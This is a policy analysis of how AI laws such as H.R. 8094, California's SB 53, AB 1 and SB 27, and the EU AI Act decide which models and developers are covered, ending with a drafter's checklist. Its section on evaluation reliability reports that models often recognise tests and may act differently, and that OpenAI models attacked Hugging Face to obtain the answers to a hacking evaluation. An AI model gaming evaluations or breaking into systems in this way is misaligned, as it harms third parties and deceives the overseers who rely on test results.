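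Outsiders may also find a model's abilities easier to check than its training compute. Bommasani and colleagues point out that others can repeat an evaluation to confirm a developer's result, whereas checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's computers. This advantage holds for models that anyone can buy access to, but less so for models the developer keeps for its own staff or abilities that safeguards hide from ordinary customers.

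Some large developers also want laws to take account of what AI models can do. Newsweek reported that in December 2026 Microsoft called for legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities and for governments to evaluate advanced models. Those proposals would need an agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities, which a disclosure law could also use.

### Who decides, and when

H.R. 8094 does not assign anyone to decide whether a model meets the risk test, so the company has to judge first. The FTC may disagree, and a court may then disagree with the FTC. The FTC must issue guidance on how to comply, which could list the tasks and scores it would use to judge a model, but the guidance would not bind a court.

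A company also has to test its model to learn whether the law applies. The five grounds range from weapons to consumer fraud, so a thorough check would need several kinds of specialist. The bill would require much of the same work from a covered company anyway, since the disclosures include performance on standard benchmarks. A small developer could therefore pay for most of the evaluation and then learn that it didn't need to publish the results.

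A developer also learns late whether the law covers it. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can't reasonably follow rules for handling training data if it learns only after deployment that they apply. H.R. 8094 mainly requires descriptions, which a developer can write afterwards, but only if it kept good records. A developer that didn't expect to be covered may not have recorded where all of its data came from.

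A developer can reduce its exposure to civil penalties by not testing. Ignorance would not exempt it from the bill, but the bill borrows its penalties from the FTC Act. Under that act, the FTC can obtain civil penalties for a rule violation only if the company knew that its conduct was unlawful or the circumstances made this reasonably clear. Alarming test results would make that easier to prove.

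Under New York City's law on hiring software, for example, employers decided for themselves whether the law covered their software. Bommasani and colleagues cite it as a case of widespread "null compliance", a term from a study in which Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the others were breaking the law or had concluded that it didn't apply to them.

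### What fourteen days' notice fixes

The FTC must give a company fourteen days' notice before enforcement, which prevents a surprise lawsuit. After the notice, the company can no longer argue that it didn't know the FTC's view, so penalties for later violations become easier to obtain.

A company becomes a covered entity when its model meets the test, and the notice only has to come before enforcement. A company that published everything on the thirteenth day after the notice would still have failed to comply in the months before it, although the FTC might well choose not to pursue that. Fourteen days is also too short to document the training data of a large model from scratch. The bill provides no procedure for disputing the notice, so a company that disagrees may have to wait for the FTC to sue.

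Small and new businesses get three months without penalties, starting on the day they become covered. Suppose a start-up releases a model on 1 March, and the FTC decides in August that the model has met the risk test since its release. The grace period would have ended on 1 June. The FTC could send its notice on 1 September and sue on 15 September, so the start-up would have had no protected time after learning that it was covered.

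Many companies would probably do nothing until the notice arrived. The bill would work better if it explicitly made duties under the risk test depend on that notice. The FTC would designate a company, give its reasons and hear objections, and the duties would begin perhaps 90 days later. The drawback is that no company would have to disclose anything under this test until the FTC had identified it.

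### More definite designs

Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its size, data, training cost, benchmark results and reach, even if it took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a model that the numerical thresholds missed. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, at its second regular meeting, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A company whose model is designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

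Annex XIII is hardly more precise than H.R. 8094, since it sets no qualifying benchmark score, but companies have more certainty because a named authority issues a dated decision. A company below the compute threshold that has not received a decision knows that the systemic-risk duties don't yet apply to it.

California has tried several ways of basing coverage on what a model can do. One draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have let developers of large models exempt themselves. A developer could do so before training began by determining that it could reasonably rule out any hazardous capability, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. The developer would have been judging a model that did not yet exist, and would have had a strong interest in the outcome. An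 Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

Under SB 53, compute determines which developers are covered, and model capabilities shape their duties. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires a large developer to describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A July 2025 version would also have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded those thresholds, according to the California Assembly (2025). Legislators later merged the separate term "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", as the California State Assembly records.

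Poor risk measurement does less harm under SB 53. A developer that wrongly concludes its model can't help anyone build a weapon is still covered, and must publish a summary of how it reached that conclusion, which others can then criticise. Under H.R. 8094, the same mistake could lead the developer to publish nothing. CSIS lists identifying dangerous capabilities among four duties that recur in American and foreign frameworks, so SB 53 follows the usual approach in treating it as a duty.

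AB 1 tightens this structure but still uses compute to determine which models count. The bill has its own definition of a dangerous capability and treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk, according to Mowshowitz. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, developers would have to assess covered models before using them internally, and the state would assign evaluators to the largest developers. Those companies would then no longer make the judgement entirely themselves.

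A legislature could also write a score into the law, as with the lead limit, such as solving 60% of a named set of hacking tasks. Companies would know exactly what to measure. But developers could game a known test, and most models might pass it within a year or two, so an agency would have to keep replacing the tasks and keep some of them unpublished. The law would also have to specify the test conditions, because they can affect the score more than the choice of model does.

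### Whether evaluations are reliable enough

The number of attempts is a good example. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If *p* is 10%, one attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and at least one of 20 attempts succeeds 88% of the time. A developer could honestly report the 10% figure, but the 88% figure may be closer to the real danger because a hacker can usually keep trying and easily see which attempt worked.

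Small tests also produce noisy scores. Suppose the legal threshold is 60% on 40 tasks, and a model would solve 65% of all tasks of that kind. The model has about a one-in-five chance of scoring below 60%. If the developer can repeat the test five times with fresh tasks and choose which result to report, the chance that at least one score falls below 60% is about two in three. With 400 tasks, the model would score below 60% on a single run only about 2% of the time.

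Researchers often ignore this problem. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only about 16% used statistical methods to compare models, and that many did not clearly define the ability they were supposed to measure. These flaws are tolerable in research, but they are serious if a company's legal duties depend on the score.

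Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test transcripts and ordinary ones. Shown one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The experiment measured only recognition, so it doesn't prove that models hide their abilities. But it means a low score could be misleading even if the developer did nothing wrong.

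The opposite problem arose when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to a hacking evaluation. A score based on stolen answers would be a poor measure of how well the models could do the tasks in the test, although the break-in itself was excellent evidence that they could hack.

The people who would run legally binding tests are not fully ready either. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues left open which risk evaluations are trustworthy enough, and suggested that testing by the American and British government institutes might provide guidance. Ziosi concluded in November 2026 that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop European officials held on what should qualify someone as an independent evaluator. News From The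 States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) found that lawmakers who want mandatory audits are still learning about the evaluator's job and its pitfalls.

Evaluations are better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended system in a supervised test, and the testers have ruled out leaked answers, then it has that ability. If it fails, it might still have succeeded with better instructions or more attempts. A law can reasonably cover a company because of a strong result, but it should be much more cautious about exempting a company because of a weak one. SB 1047's early exemption was flawed because it was not cautious enough about this.

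### A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 4 × 10^25 operations. The model has 2 million monthly users and nobody can download it, so only the risk test could bring it under H.R. 8094. It solves 28 of the 40 hacking exercises in a published set, each of which requires breaking into a prepared system and finding a hidden piece of text. It also writes working attacks for 15 of 100 real software flaws that the makers have since fixed. The public version refuses most requests to attack anything.

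Other laws can classify this model by its compute alone:

| Law or rule | Result |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not a frontier model |
| California AB 1 | Frontier model |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk, unless the developer rebuts this |
| H.R. 8094, risk test | Open to argument |

The FTC would have a good case that the model qualifies. Hacking was one of the order's three examples, and few tasks more clearly "could pose a significant risk to security". Developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack, including a cyberattack, as a credible concern, according to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. Solving 70% of the exercises is a high score by ordinary standards. The refusals matter little if someone can remove them with 10^22 operations of further training, or 0.025% of the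 original compute. A broad reading is also less harmful because coverage only requires disclosure.

The developer would answer that solving exercises is different from carrying out attacks. The solutions may be online, and the model may have seen them in training. With only 40 exercises, a score of 70% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 84%. Security staff use the same skill to find flaws and fix them. Stronger models are already on sale, so this one may add little to what attackers can do. The developer's best argument is that if this model qualifies, so do most recent general-purpose models, and the bill's three numerical tests would have little effect. Courts try to avoid readings that make parts of a statute pointless.

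That last argument has some force, but the user test would still cover popular models with weak abilities, and the bill doesn't require a model to be more dangerous than its competitors. On the text alone, the FTC has the better case. That case would be much weaker under the order, which required a serious risk and gave "powerful" cyber operations against a wide range of targets as its example.

Several kinds of evidence could settle the matter:

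- **Attacks on current software.** Independent testers could choose widely used, fully updated programs after the model's training ended, so that it couldn't have memorised the flaws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, notes that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 was able to compromise the Firefox browser. A similar result here, against an up-to-date version, would be very hard for the developer to explain away.
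- **Help to novices.** Testers could give the same targets to two groups without hacking skills, one with the model and one with a search engine and older models. The difference between them would measure what the model adds.
- **The cost of modification.** An outside team could try to remove the refusals through the developer's own fine-tuning service and record the time and money it needed.
- **The conditions behind the published scores.** The 15 working attacks mean more if each took one attempt than if each took a thousand attempts and an expert's help.

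If the model fails to break into up-to-date software and novices do no better with it than without it, a court could reasonably find that it doesn't meet the significant-risk test. If it repeatedly breaks into such software, then regardless of its compute, it meets the test under any sensible reading.

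## Combining the tests: company size, exemptions and worked cases

Whether a law joins its tests with "or" or "and" can affect which developers it covers as much as the thresholds do. H.R. 8094 joins its four tests with "or", so a model that meets the significant-risk test brings its provider under the bill even if the model is small and has few users. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations *and* have had more than $500 million in revenue.

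### "Or" and "and"

Suppose there are 110 developers and a legislature means to cover 10 of them. Each test it could use misses a share *m* of the 10 and wrongly covers a share *f* of the other 100. If the tests make their mistakes independently, *n* of them joined by "or" miss a share m^n of the intended developers and wrongly cover 1 − (1 − f)^n of the others. Joined by "and", they miss 1 − (1 − m)^n and wrongly cover f^n. With *m* at 20% and *f* at 10%, the expected numbers are:

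| Definition | Intended developers missed (of 10) | Others covered (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 2 | 10 |
| Two tests joined by "and" | 3.6 | 1 |
| Two tests joined by "or" | 0.4 | 19 |
| Four tests joined by "or" | Almost none | 34 |

In practice, the tests overlap because the same few companies tend to have the most compute, users and revenue. But H.R. 8094's compute and user tests measure quite different things, and a definition that uses both will cover many companies that meet only one.

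A definition that joins its tests with "or" is at least as broad as its loosest test. If a court read the significant-risk test as broadly as its words allow, most recent general-purpose models would meet it, and raising the compute threshold to 10^27 would exempt hardly anyone. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns about this over-inclusion, in which fairly harmless models face unnecessary regulation. If the tests were joined with "and" instead, the definition could be no broader than its strictest test.

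The choice between "and" and "or" also affects how much a company has to check. To be sure that H.R. 8094 doesn't apply, a company has to confirm that it meets none of the four tests, including the one that requires evaluating dangerous abilities. A developer with $200 million in revenue can tell from its accounts alone that SB 53's heavier duties don't apply. Using "and" also makes the duties easier to avoid, because a company only has to stay below one threshold.

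SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests, but a developer that meets only the compute test still has the lighter duties. Under Anthropic's proposed framework, a developer that fails the company-size test has no duties, so a mistake in that test has more serious consequences.

Definitions that mix "and" with "or" need clear grouping, which numbered paragraphs provide. Anthropic's framework, for example, covers a company that meets a compute test and either a revenue test or a spending test. If a drafter wrote these as a single string of conditions, the definition could cover a company that had spent $1 billion on research but never trained a large model.

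### Revenue, spending and training cost

A law with a threshold of 10^25 operations needs a separate way to exempt small companies, because that much compute now costs about $14 million at $2 an hour per chip. Some early supporters of compute thresholds thought that a law wouldn't need a separate test of company size. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* pointed out that only a developer with at least tens of millions of dollars could train one of the largest models, so a high enough threshold would exclude smaller companies.

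SB 53 measures company size by revenue. Legislators raised its threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. As a result, a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a safety framework, summarise its catastrophic risk assessments or give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts, but it can be a poor guide to a company's AI work. SB 53 counts gross revenue from any business, so a carmaker that trains one model just above 10^26 operations is a large frontier developer, while a laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors but sells nothing is not. The test also lags because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. If a developer's revenue grows from $100 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027, it counts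 as large only from January 2028.

New York first measured company size by spending and later switched to revenue. The original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million in compute on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley. The $5 million test mattered only for models distilled from a frontier model, which also counted as frontier models and could be much cheaper. Any other frontier model had to cost more than $100 million anyway. At $2 an hour, distilling a model with 5 × 10^24 operations costs about $7 million. The $100 million total would still have excluded a small company that had done this once.

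The amended act uses SB 53's $500 million revenue test. A laboratory with no revenue that has spent $300 million training frontier models could have counted as large under the original wording but no longer does. The change made the two states' laws easier to follow together, but it removed the test that would have covered a rich laboratory without a product.

California's newest bills return to spending thresholds. AB 1's strongest duties apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it covers a "very large frontier developer" that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has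 trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The bill targets five companies, according to *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), from the local news site Focal News.

There is reason to keep SB 27's coverage narrow. The bill contains transparency requirements (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), but it would also limit the share of its computing power a company can devote to AI research and make companies wait before using a new model in that research. For a company covered by mistake, these restrictions would be a much heavier burden than writing a report.

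Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, point out that the $1 billion test counts only research on models above 10^25 operations. Suppose a company spends $1.4 billion a year on AI research, with $800 million going to models above that threshold and $600 million to smaller ones. It would not be a very large frontier developer. This is a weakness in the test, because a company that learned to do more with small models could no longer be covered by the law even while spending more each year.

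A test can also use the cost of training one model. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a federal bill from July 2026 that would cover models costing at least $100 million to train and let the Department of Homeland Security order them slowed or shut down. At $2 an hour, $100 million currently buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so the test covers slightly smaller models than a 10^26 threshold would.

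It won't stay stricter, because if a dollar buys twice as much compute every 2.1 years, $100 million will buy 10^26 operations in about a year. Training methods are also improving. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the two trends together cut the cost of that ability almost fourfold a year, and a model that costs $100 million now could cost about $6.5 million in two years. Both rates are uncertain, but a law that aims at a fixed level of danger should not rely on a fixed training cost. A test of a company's yearly spending is less affected, because frontier companies have usually spent their savings on more research.

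### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the strongest case for company-based tests in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that facts about the developer should determine whether a frontier AI law applies, and that the law's duties should address the developer's activities as a whole. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Counting planned spending removes the delay in SB 53's revenue test.

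They mainly argue that some risks don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a developer has a very capable agent with no knowledge of how to create biological threats, and a much weaker model that has this knowledge. A law that regulates each model separately could fail to address the danger, particularly if the weaker model is below its threshold.

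They argue that an AI developer that keeps changing its models and the software around them is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and American law often regulates financial firms as a whole. A drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because of what its manufacturer does next, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time.

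A company-based law also depends less on defining a "new model". SB 53 requires a report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, which leaves room for argument if the developer updates its models every few weeks. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in whatever it is training, storing or selling, and report major decisions between those dates. Such a rule would have covered the efficient Claude models of 2026 without any change to a compute threshold.

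These are good arguments for company-wide duties, but weaker arguments that a law must select companies by their spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a statute could use a 10^26 compute test to identify developers and then regulate each one as a whole, which they call a possible intermediate step. This approach would keep some drawbacks of a compute test but still provide most of what they want from disclosure.

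Spending isn't simple to count either. Suppose a developer spends $600 million on compute for training and experiments, $250 million on research staff and $200 million on running AI agents that write its research code. The total is $1.05 billion with the agents and $850 million without them. The sample definition covers "any activity intended to develop or train" advanced models, which probably includes the agents. But it doesn't specify how to divide the pay of an engineer who works half the week on research and half on a product. A drafter has to settle these questions as carefully as how to count operations, though a spending test has the advantage that accountants already deal with similar questions.

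The most serious objection to a company-size test is that a small company could build a dangerous model. A company that spent $100 million reproducing a leading model would reach only a tenth of the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate developers behind the frontier, and they put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. A disclosure law can partly address the problem by requiring a short report, which costs little, from everyone above a modest compute threshold and applying the company-size test only to expensive duties.

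They worry less about companies that split their spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so a sudden reorganisation would be conspicuous. This reasoning seems right for subsidiaries, but it doesn't address companies linked by contract. Lifland and colleagues describe how a very large developer could let independent start-ups do AI research with its models and later benefit from the results. An affiliate rule wouldn't combine these companies, because none of them controls another.

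Company tests work best for models that a developer uses only internally, because research spending counts whether or not the public sees the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets. SB 53 would also cover that developer if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. H.R. 8094 probably wouldn't, because a company trading with its own money isn't providing anyone with anything from the model. If the company managed other people's money, the answer would be less clear, because its clients might be receiving "services from" the model.

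Even when a law covers a developer, the public may not see what the developer reports. Under SB 53, developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, and these summaries are confidential. Legislators removed them from the public disclosures in the same round of changes that raised the revenue threshold.

### Exemptions and lighter duties

H.R. 8094 has no company-size test. Instead, it protects smaller companies and open developers through exemptions and special rules, several of which work differently from how they first appear.

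The bill's minimum size for a foundation model, "generally" one billion parameters, has no practical effect on the compute test. To use 10^26 operations on a one-billion-parameter model, a developer would need about 1.7 × 10^16 training tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The minimum matters for small models that are popular or risky. A model with 900 million parameters and 12 million users might be outside the bill, but because of the word "generally", the FTC and the courts would have to decide. Replacing it with "at least" would make the rule more certain, but developers would then know exactly how small a model must be to avoid the law.

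The exemption for a "fully open-source" model applies whichever test the model meets. If the developer releases everything the FTC decides to require, even a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and proven able to write malware is exempt. The exemption applies to the model no matter who runs it, so a cloud company running an unmodified copy does not have to make disclosures for it. If another company fine-tunes the model and keeps the result private, the new version is not open and therefore not exempt.

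Exempting open models from disclosing training data makes more sense than exempting them from disclosing benchmark results, known limitations and how the developer responds to accidents, which people can't learn by reading the code. Drafters could exempt open models only from the disclosures that openness makes redundant. SB 53 has no exemption for open models, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify.

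Any "new business", meaning one that has operated for less than a year, can use the three-month grace period whatever its size, so a laboratory founded with $2 billion would qualify. A small team that has worked for 18 months would qualify only if it met the federal small-business size standard for its industry. The bill also doesn't count affiliates, so a large company might try to obtain the grace period by launching its model through a new subsidiary. This flaw is minor because the company would gain only three months.

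The lighter rule for derived models has a more important gap. A provider can link to the original developer's disclosures only if the original model complies with the regulations. If the original developer has published nothing, or its model is exempt, the bill doesn't specify what the provider of the derived model must disclose. That provider might have to give a full account of training data it has never seen. The FTC could limit the duty to what the provider knows or can reasonably find out, and Congress could easily add that limit to the bill.

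New York exempts accredited universities in the state doing academic research, and Empire AI, a public-private research partnership. Cooley notes that California has no such exemption. Few universities can afford 10^26 operations, so the exemption has little effect today, but it would matter more if the threshold were 10^25. A drafter who copies the exemption should state who takes over the duties if a university sells its model to a company.

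New York also dropped its clause on distillation, which took a model's origin into account and so could cover distilled models that no reasonable compute threshold would catch. The clause was difficult to apply because a developer may unknowingly train on web text that contains another model's answers, and the original company may not know that someone distilled its model. A narrower clause could cover only deliberate distillation of a frontier model.

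### Hosts and other providers

H.R. 8094 imposes duties on anyone who "provides use of or services from" a qualifying foundation model. This covers a developer with its own chatbot and seems to cover a cloud company that runs other developers' models for customers. A company that only rents out chips isn't a provider, because it supplies only computing power. The provider is whoever runs a model on those chips. An insurer whose staff use a chatbot isn't a provider either, but it may become one by offering the chatbot to policyholders.

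Sites that distribute model files are harder to classify. Someone who downloads a model from Hugging Face runs it elsewhere, so one could argue that the site provides a copy rather than the "use" of a model. But the download test makes sense only if offering a model for download can make someone a covered entity. On a broad reading, the site would owe disclosures for every non-exempt foundation model it carries, including the majority made by outside developers. Congress almost certainly doesn't intend this, and a sentence excluding sites that merely store or distribute files would prevent it.

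The lighter disclosure rule applies to a model "derived from or built upon" another. Read literally, it doesn't cover a cloud company that runs the original model unchanged. That company would have to make the full disclosures, while a competitor that fine-tunes the same model could mostly link to the developer's page. The FTC would probably interpret the rule more generously.

There is still a case for including hosts. If a foreign developer ignores American law, an American host may be the only company the FTC can easily reach. A host also knows things the developer doesn't, such as what it does with customers' prompts. It would be enough to require hosts to link to the developer's disclosures, describe their own data practices and state whether they have changed the model.

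### Avoidance near a threshold

There seems to be no documented case of a developer stopping training just below 10^26 operations to escape a law. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that developers may have an incentive to do so, because the total depends on many debatable counting choices, but give no example. The Claude models below the threshold are weak evidence of this, since better training methods explain why they needed less compute and Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold.

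Outsiders would struggle to detect avoidance even if it were common. The usual sign would be a cluster of models just below the threshold and a gap just above it, but the best outside estimates of compute can be wrong by a factor of three. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations from one trained with 1.5 × 10^26, and the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that avoidance is rare. A regulator could look for the pattern by requesting records from every developer whose estimated compute falls between about 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 operations.

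A developer's incentive to train just below a compute threshold depends on what the law requires. Stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^26 would raise a model's loss by only about 1%, if the exponent in the scaling law is 0.05. But a start-up that avoided SB 53 this way would escape little more than writing a short report and reporting serious incidents. A large developer would escape more work, though several already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 27 would create a much stronger incentive because it restricts research itself.

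Lifland and colleagues expect companies to respond to SB 27 by using models below 10^25 operations for their research, and by choosing whichever measure of compute makes their research share look smallest. These forecasts are plausible, though nobody has yet had to obey the bill and the forecasters want a stricter version of it. In Europe, where platforms with enough users face heavy duties, companies such as Zalando have disputed how the Commission counts users. A developer near an American threshold would probably also start by disputing the count, since that costs less than changing the model.

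Developers can use ordinary accounting tactics to stay under revenue and spending thresholds. A developer with $505 million in revenue might delay a $10 million contract from December to January. Averaging over three years, as the FRONTIER Act in effect does by using 36-month totals, makes this tactic less useful but delays coverage of fast-growing companies. It would be better to cover any company that exceeds the threshold in either of its last two years.

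### Five companies under three definitions

The table assumes that none of the five companies has trained another large model, that chips cost $2 an hour, and that AB 1 keeps SB 53's definitions except for the new compute and spending thresholds. It leaves out the significant-risk test, which could bring any of them under H.R. 8094.

| Company | H.R. 8094 | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company with a closed model at 5 × 10^25 operations and 50 million monthly users | Covered by the user test | Not covered; the model is below 10^26, and revenue alone isn't enough | Covered, and probably large; the run alone cost about $69 million |
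| Start-up with a model at 2 × 10^26 and $40 million in revenue | Covered by the compute test once it offers the model to others | Covered, with the lighter duties because of its revenue | Covered, and large if the $278 million run fell within one year |
| Developer of an open model at 3 × 10^25 with 20 million monthly downloads | Exempt if "fully open-source"; otherwise covered by the download test if users typically download once | Not covered; the model is below 10^26 | Covered; large only if its yearly research spending exceeds $100 million |
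| Company that fine-tunes another's model, originally trained with 2 × 10^26 | Covered if the original developer's operations count | Probably not covered, unless it used more than 10^26 itself | Covered if the fine-tuning took more than 10^25; otherwise probably not |
| Cloud host of others' models with 15 million users | Covered if one of the models has over 10 million users in total, or meets another test | Not covered; it trained nothing | Not covered; it trained nothing |

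SB 53 was meant to spare small companies, but it clearly covers only the start-up. The rich company has no duties under the law, even though it has 50 million users. This isn't necessarily a mistake in a law about catastrophic risk, if the rich company's model is less capable than the start-up's. But training methods have improved so much that the rich company's model could easily be more capable.

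If the rich company had also trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations but never released it, the company would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a safety framework. Its popular model would still not need its own report.

The start-up's position changes most under AB 1. It has little revenue, but it would be subject to the state's assigned evaluators because it spent $278 million on one training run. This is the right result if the aim is to find companies that can afford to build dangerous systems. If the start-up spends $60 million the next year on improving the same model, it might no longer count as large, even though the model is still on sale. A drafter should decide whether the heavier duties continue for as long as the model is on sale.

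The fine-tuning case shows that a lower compute threshold can make a clause cover more companies even if its wording stays the same. Few companies will use 10^26 operations to modify someone else's model, but many software companies could afford 10^25. Cooley already advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether New York's law applies to them, and AB 1 would make that advice relevant to more of them.

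The host's total of 15 million users doesn't determine whether H.R. 8094 covers it. The host might offer 30 models with half a million users each. If one of these models has 50 million users through other companies, the host is a covered entity and, on a plain reading, must make disclosures for all 30. If none of them passes 10 million users anywhere or meets another test, the host doesn't have to disclose anything. The host can't tell from its own records which case applies.

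### A drafter's checklist

- Match the connecting word to the duties. "Or" is suitable for short disclosures that cost little if the law covers a company by mistake, and "and" for audits, evaluators or limits on research.
- Give a developer that meets the compute test but not the company-size test a few light duties rather than none. Otherwise the start-up with a model at 2 × 10^26 operations disappears from view.
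- Measure a company's size by its spending as well as its revenue, and count affiliates. Include planned spending, and list the costs that count.
- State which of a covered company's models each duty applies to. The popular model at 5 × 10^25 needs a report only if the law asks for one.
- Define "fully open-source" by listing what a developer must publish, and exempt such models only from disclosures that the release already makes.
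- For a modified model, state whose operations count, who has to report, and what happens if the original developer has disclosed nothing.
- Decide whether hosts are covered. If they are, let a host that changes nothing link to the developer's disclosures, and make coverage depend on numbers that the host can obtain.
- Set an end date or an exit rule for companies whose users, revenue or spending fall below the threshold.
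- Before introducing the bill, apply the definition to a dozen real and invented companies, including one just below each threshold, and rewrite any clause on which two careful readers disagree.
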